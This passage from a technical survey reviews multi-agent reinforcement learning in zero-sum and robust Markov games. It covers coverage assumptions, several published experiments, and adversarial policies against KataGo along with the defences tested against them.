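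The DORIS algorithm keeps a probability distribution over a class of policies. After each episode, it optimistically estimates how well every policy would have done against the opponent and shifts probability towards the better ones. The total shortfall over $K$ episodes grows as $\sqrt K$. If all players run DORIS, the mixture of the policies they have used is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, which in a two-player zero-sum game gives an approximate Nash equilibrium. Like the offline method of Zhang, Bai and Jiang, DORIS is practical only for small classes, because it must evaluate every policy.

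### Robust games in 2026

Recent work studies how to learn policies that still perform well if the environment changes after training. In a robust Markov game, the transition probabilities may differ by up to a set amount from the nominal ones, which are those seen in training. The value of a pair of policies is its value under the worst such change. The coverage problem returns because the worst change may lead to states that are rare or absent in the environment where the learner explores.

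Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, let the worst case always favour the minimiser, so the players still share one payoff and the game stays zero-sum. Their algorithm combines confidence sets with a version of the exploiter. With probability $1-p$ it plays its current pair of policies. Otherwise it replaces one policy, chosen at random, with an estimated best response to the other.

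Zhou and Wei still assume coverage. They require that, in every episode after the first, the situations the current policies would meet in the worst case are at most a fixed factor more likely than in all the data collected so far. Their algorithm collects those data itself, but outside special cases the data are not guaranteed to meet this requirement. In linear games where only the best responses provide the coverage, a small $p$ gives poor data and a large $p$ wastes episodes. The best $p$ is of order $K^{-1/3}$, and the total loss then grows as $K^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt K$. At this rate, halving the average loss takes eight times as many episodes, instead of the usual four.

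Their bound is also less informative about equilibria than those of Xie and colleagues or Jin and colleagues. It limits the sum of the differences between the equilibrium value and the value of each policy pair played, and these differences can be negative. In the one-step game with rows $(3,0)$ and $(1,2)$ and value 1.5, playing row one against column one adds $-1.5$ to this sum, although the duality gap of this pair is 3. A small sum therefore doesn't certify a Nash equilibrium, as Zhou and Wei note.

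*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) studies robust games with any number of players, in which each player guards against its own worst case. Such games are generally not zero-sum even with two players, and the goal is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Each player has $d$ features of the state and its own action. One of the paper's two algorithms uses a generative sampler, which it queries at no more than $d(d+1)/2$ representative state-action pairs per player. It needs about $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ samples, where $H$ is the number of steps. With 50 features, ten steps and $\varepsilon = 1$, that is at most 1,275 pairs per player and more than 100 trillion samples.

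The other algorithm explores more than the nominal environment. Gai and Shi cite a proof that learning a robust policy from the nominal environment alone is impossible in the worst case, even for a single agent in the tabular setting. Earlier work avoided this result by assuming that the lowest robust value is zero. Gai and Shi instead let the learner choose a value function and then play in whichever permitted environment is worst for that function. This access is weaker than a full sampler, because the learner must still play each episode from start to finish. But someone has to supply the worst-case environments, which engineers who train robots in simulation can often do by changing the simulator's parameters.

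## Experiments and game-playing systems

An experiment could test a coverage assumption by training the same learner on well-explored and on poorly explored data and comparing the duality gaps. Few published experiments on zero-sum Markov games do anything similar. Most use a single source of data, and many measure something easier to compute than the gap.

Lagoudakis and Parr trained players for grid football and for a flow-control problem in which a router sends jobs to a server. Perolat and colleagues tested AGPI-Q on the bidding game Alesia. Gautam and colleagues tested over-relaxed minimax Q-learning with neural networks. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies...*, Ding, Su and colleagues (2022) trained networks on video games. Chen and colleagues' 2026 paper on KL regularisation has no experiments in its main text, so it is still open whether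 a penalty can replace margins in practice.

| Game | Source of data | Function class | Measure | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, 4 by 4 | Random play | Linear, 900 weights | Results against an optimal player | Left to random play |
| Football, 8 by 8 | Random play, or every state and joint action | Linear, 1,400 weights | Score against the player with full data | Tested |
| Flow control | Random play from random starting states | Cubic polynomials, 16 weights | Cost against an optimal opponent | Built in |
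| Alesia | Uniform states and actions | Regression trees | Error of the values | Built in |
| Guard-Invader and football | The learner's own play | Neural network | Training loss | Not measured |
| Small random games | The learner's own play | Tables or neural networks | Exact gap, or reward of a trained opponent | Not measured |
| Six video games | The learner's own play, with or without an exploiter | Neural networks | Reward of a trained opponent | Varied, but not measured |

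### Football and flow control

Lagoudakis and Parr used least-squares policy iteration, a close relative of fitted value iteration. In each round, the method solves a system of linear equations to estimate the value that the current policy guarantees, then improves the policy by solving matrix games. It reuses all its samples in every round.

Lagoudakis and Parr trained players for football on a 4 by 4 field, which has 12,000 combinations of state and joint action. The training data came from up to 500 games between two random players. Such a game lasts about 60 steps, so 500 games provide about 30,000 samples. Each trained player then played 1,000 games against an optimal player, which Lagoudakis and Parr had computed exactly. They repeated the experiment 20 times. More training data gave better players, though they warn that approximation error may keep the trained players from ever matching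 the optimal one.

Testing a policy against an equilibrium opponent is less demanding than testing it against a best response. In the matrix with rows $(3,0)$ and $(1,2)$, the equilibrium minimiser mixes its columns equally, and both rows then earn 1.5. A maximiser who always plays row one therefore scores as well as an equilibrium player, although a minimiser who always played column two would hold it to 0. A policy's shortfall against an equilibrium opponent is thus only a lower bound on its share of the duality gap.

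In flow control, the state is the number of jobs waiting in a buffer of length 100. The router sets the probability that a new job arrives to 0.2 or 0.9, and the server sets the probability that a job leaves to 0.1 or 0.8. The router tries to minimize a cost that depends on the queue length and both choices, while the server tries to maximize it. After about 100 training episodes of 100 steps each, the learned players were indistinguishable from optimal ones when they faced an optimal opponent. The optimal policies randomize in at most one state, so most wrong choices should worsen a player's result even against this opponent, at least in the states that come up in play.

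Every flow-control episode started from a random buffer length, which provided much of the data's coverage of buffer lengths. Under random play, the queue grows by one job every ten steps on average, so filling an empty buffer would take around 1,000 steps, ten times the length of an episode.

Lagoudakis and Parr directly compared two sources of training data on the 8 by 8 football field. They fitted a benchmark player to two samples of each of the 201,600 combinations of state and joint action, one for each order in which the players can move. They then trained other players with the same features on up to 2,000 random games, which gave at most 400,000 samples. The largest of these datasets was about the same size as the benchmark's 403,200 samples, so the two differed mainly in which situations they covered. Lagoudakis and Parr report that random play produced strong players after relatively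 few games.

This is limited evidence that random play can cover a small football game well enough for these features. The only opponent was the benchmark player, and although Lagoudakis and Parr judged it to be very strong, they describe that judgement as anecdotal.

No player was trained on the 40 by 40 field, which has about 128 million combinations of state and joint action. Random players there would mostly wander without meeting or scoring, so learning would take a huge number of samples. Instead, the players trained on the 8 by 8 field were tested on the larger one, and those trained on random games almost matched the benchmark there too. The features describe distances between the players and to the goal, scaled to the size of the field, so what a player learned on the small field still applied on the large one, even without data from it.

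### Value errors on Alesia

In Alesia, a token starts in the middle of a row of five boxes, and each player has a budget of 20. Each turn, the players bet simultaneously and both lose what they bet. The token moves one box towards the higher bidder's side, or stays where it is if the bets are equal. A player wins when the token leaves the board on that player's side.

The game has 2,205 non-terminal states and 222,605 combinations of state and joint bet. Perolat and colleagues drew 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 states uniformly, then drew each player's bet uniformly from those the player could afford. This requires a generative sampler and gives every combination a positive probability, so the sampling distribution covers the whole game by design. The data are still sparse. The opening position has 400 joint bets, and a dataset of 10,000 samples contains four or five of them on average. The regression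 trees have to estimate the others from similar situations.

Perolat and colleagues ran AGPI-Q for ten iterations, with one to five evaluation steps in each, and repeated every experiment 20 times. For all three sample sizes, the error fell faster in the early iterations with more evaluation steps but was larger at the end. This agrees with the error bound for AGPI-Q, which includes the number of evaluation steps as an extra factor.

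The error here is the mean squared difference between the learned values and the exact ones, which Perolat and colleagues computed by value iteration. This average can be small even when the errors at some states are large. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was badly wrong at some budgets. All values lie between $-1$ and $1$, but the scales on the maps of absolute error run up to between 0.64 and 0.8, depending on the position of the token.

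Value error is also an unreliable guide to the duality gap. A large error that is the same in every entry of a matrix leaves the equilibrium strategies unchanged, while a tiny uneven error can change them. Because there were only 2,205 states, Perolat and colleagues could have computed exact best responses to the learned policies, which is easier than the exact value iteration they ran as a baseline.

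### Training loss

Gautam and colleagues used a version of grid football and a game called Guard-Invader, in which an invader tries to reach a door and a guard tries to catch it as far from the door as possible. They describe the games as having 49 and 121 states, which are probably the numbers of cells on 7 by 7 and 11 by 11 grids. A network with two hidden layers learned from its own play with $\gamma = 0.95$. It chose all its actions at random at first and 10 percent of them at random by the end.

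On the larger football grid, over-relaxation with $u = 1.2$ reduced the final training loss from 0.177 to 0.021, but with $u = 2$ the loss rose to 0.356. On the smaller Guard-Invader grid, the loss fell from 0.862 to 0.143 with $u = 1.7$. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the method converges faster than ordinary minimax Q-learning if $u$ is well chosen.

The training loss is the mean squared difference between the network's estimates and its own targets. It can be zero for a useless policy, as in the ten-stage game when no episode has reached the last state. Since $u$ is part of the target, losses at different values of $u$ measure distances to different functions. The experiment doesn't compute a best response or a duality gap, so it can't show which setting produces the best policy.

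Nor does the contraction argument for over-relaxation cover these games, because two players who both step into free cells always change the state.

### Nash-DQN and the trained opponent

Nash-DQN, an algorithm by Ding and colleagues, trains a network on targets computed from matrix games, much like the Minimax-DQN that Fan and co-authors described in 2020. It collects its own data by having both players usually follow the equilibrium of the current estimate and sometimes move at random.

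A variant adds an exploiter, similar to the one in Golf_with_Exploiter. A second network estimates how the main player's current policy fares against a best response, and during training the exploiter plays the best reply according to that network. The theoretical versions of both algorithms need optimistic bonuses for their guarantees, but Ding and colleagues use occasional random moves instead.

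The first experiments tested the algorithms on two randomly generated games small enough to compute the duality gap exactly. One game had three states, three actions per player and three steps, and the other had six of each. Without neural networks, both algorithms reduced the gap faster than self-play, fictitious self-play (in which each player learns a best response to its opponent's past strategies) and double oracle (in which each player learns a best response to an equilibrium mixture of those strategies). The advantage was larger in the larger game.

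The neural-network versions were tested by freezing the learned policy and training a new opponent against it for 30,000 episodes with DQN, the standard single-agent method. To check the accuracy of this test, an opponent was also trained against the true equilibrium policy. An exact best response to that policy would have earned 0.29 in the smaller game and 0.13 in the larger one, but the trained opponents earned 0.26 and 0.04, so the test underestimates what an opponent can gain.

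In the larger game, the trained opponent earned an average of 1.37 against self-play, 0.51 against the best of the older methods, 0.14 against Nash-DQN and 0.20 against its variant with an exploiter. Even an equilibrium policy concedes 0.13, so self-play lost about 1.24 more than an equilibrium policy would, and Nash-DQN about 0.01 more. The averages are over 1,000 episodes with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the difference between the two versions of Nash-DQN may be noise.

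The larger experiments used five Atari games and a volleyball game, all cut to 300 steps. The networks took the console's memory as input instead of the screen. Ding and colleagues trained each method five times for 50,000 episodes, then trained opponents against every resulting policy for 10,000 episodes from three random starting points. For each method, the table gives the trained opponents' reward against the policy that was hardest to exploit, so lower values are better.

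| Game | Self-play | Neural fictitious self-play | Nash-DQN | Nash-DQN with exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slime Volleyball | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Boxing | 68.89 | 27.63 | −74.57 | 36.92 |
| Double Dunk | 5.75 | 2.61 | −0.25 | 1.76 |
| Pong | 4.84 | 3.59 | −1.72 | 0.43 |
| Tennis | 4.35 | 3.11 | −0.35 | 1.88 |
| Surround | 1.64 | 1.32 | 1.03 | 1.33 |

Self-play in Boxing produced a policy that hides in a corner. This works against opponents that can't find it, but a trained opponent that learned to reach the corner then quickly learned to win by a wide margin. Nash-DQN learned to approach and fight instead.

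These games are symmetric, so a best response never earns less than 0 on average, because it could at least copy the policy it faces. An opponent that loses a boxing match by 75 points is therefore far from a best response. Its loss shows that the policy is hard for a new DQN learner to beat after 10,000 episodes of training, but a stronger opponent might still find a weakness. Ding and colleagues repeated the test with 50,000 episodes in five of the games. The policies stayed hard to exploit in four of them, but the opponent trained for longer found weaknesses in the Double Dunk policy.

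A trained opponent can thus prove that a policy is exploitable, but failing to exploit the policy doesn't prove the opposite. That proof requires an upper bound on the gap, such as the difference between the upper and lower value estimates in the optimistic and pessimistic algorithms, and none of these experiments computes one.

The comparison between the two versions of Nash-DQN also provides some evidence about exploration. Both update the main network by the same rule, but the main player faces different opponents while collecting data. The version with an exploiter was easier to exploit in five of the six games, so these results do not show that its data were better. The evidence is weak in either direction, because the results vary a lot between runs and the trained opponents were far from perfect. Ding and colleagues suspect that Surround needs better exploration. Ding also describes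 this six-game study in the 2026 text.

### Go programs and their adversaries

Go is a turn-based game with perfect information, and a program can simulate it exactly from any position. KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

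"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" trains an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, which turns the search for a winning strategy into a single-agent problem. The adversary started from a random network and learned only from its own moves in these games. Because it would have lost every game at first, it began by playing earlier versions of KataGo that searched less. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights.

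The adversary, trained with less than 14 percent of KataGo's training compute, won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72 percent when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. It gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, and KataGo does not detect that the whole group is about to be captured. The adversary plays badly against other opponents and loses to human amateurs.

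Wang and colleagues point out that such an adversary gives a lower bound on how much a best response could gain. To bound the duality gap, let a win be worth 1 and a loss $-1$, and suppose that KataGo plays both sides. If the adversary wins 97 percent of games on average over the two colours, the gap is at least $2 \times 0.94 = 1.88$, so a program can beat every human and still have a gap close to the maximum of 2. When KataGo searches ten million positions per move, the same calculation gives a gap of at least 0.88.

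Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about the attacks, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the programs that lose to ring attacks. Human experts can also learn the attack and use it without a computer.

#### Attempts at defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried one of them, starting a small share of self-play games (0.08 percent in December 2022, later a few tenths of a percent) from positions typical of the attack. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. But a retrained adversary won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 network when that network searched 4,096 positions per move. It won 27 percent when the network searched 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of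 the research.

The developer then added positions from the new attacks to the training data. Another adversary still won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 network when the network searched 65,536 positions per move. A separate adversary found a weakness that doesn't involve rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't legally recapture. It won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network when the network searched 512 positions per move.

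In the second defence, KataGo and an adversary took turns training for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained on a mixture of 82 percent self-play and 18 percent games against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, each new version of KataGo learned to beat all earlier adversaries almost every time. But the final adversary won 42 percent of games against the final version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. A new adversary from outside the nine rounds won 81 percent when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, after training with less than 5 percent of KataGo's compute.

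For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program reached professional strength, but it too lost to ring attacks. KataGo's developer notes in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that the attacks on the transformer and on the nine-round defence both still target ring-shaped groups.

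#### What Go implies for the theorems

None of these results contradicts a theorem about fitted value iteration. KataGo uses a different method, which trains its value estimate to predict who wins its self-play games and its policy to imitate a tree search. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues measured regression errors or a concentrability coefficient.

The error-propagation theorem would also give no useful guarantee for Go if a program ran fitted value iteration. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible states and no element of chance, so the concentrability coefficient is extremely large whatever the data. The exact simulator lets the learner sample any position, but there are far too many to sample them all. KataGo started more than 99 percent of its self-play games without the special positions.

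Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only against an equally strong copy that reasons the same way may discourage exploration and leave the program stuck with a faulty method for judging whether a group of stones is safe. In the terms of the offline proofs, self-play would then lack the data on deviations that unilateral coverage requires. This link to the proofs is an inference, and no experiment on KataGo has tested it.

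Missing data are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The nine-round defence was trained on many games with ring attacks, but it still lost to new variants that humans find barely harder to defend against than the old ones. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks fail to learn a general representation of ring shapes even from many examples. In the proofs, this would be a function approximation error, which better coverage alone does not remove.
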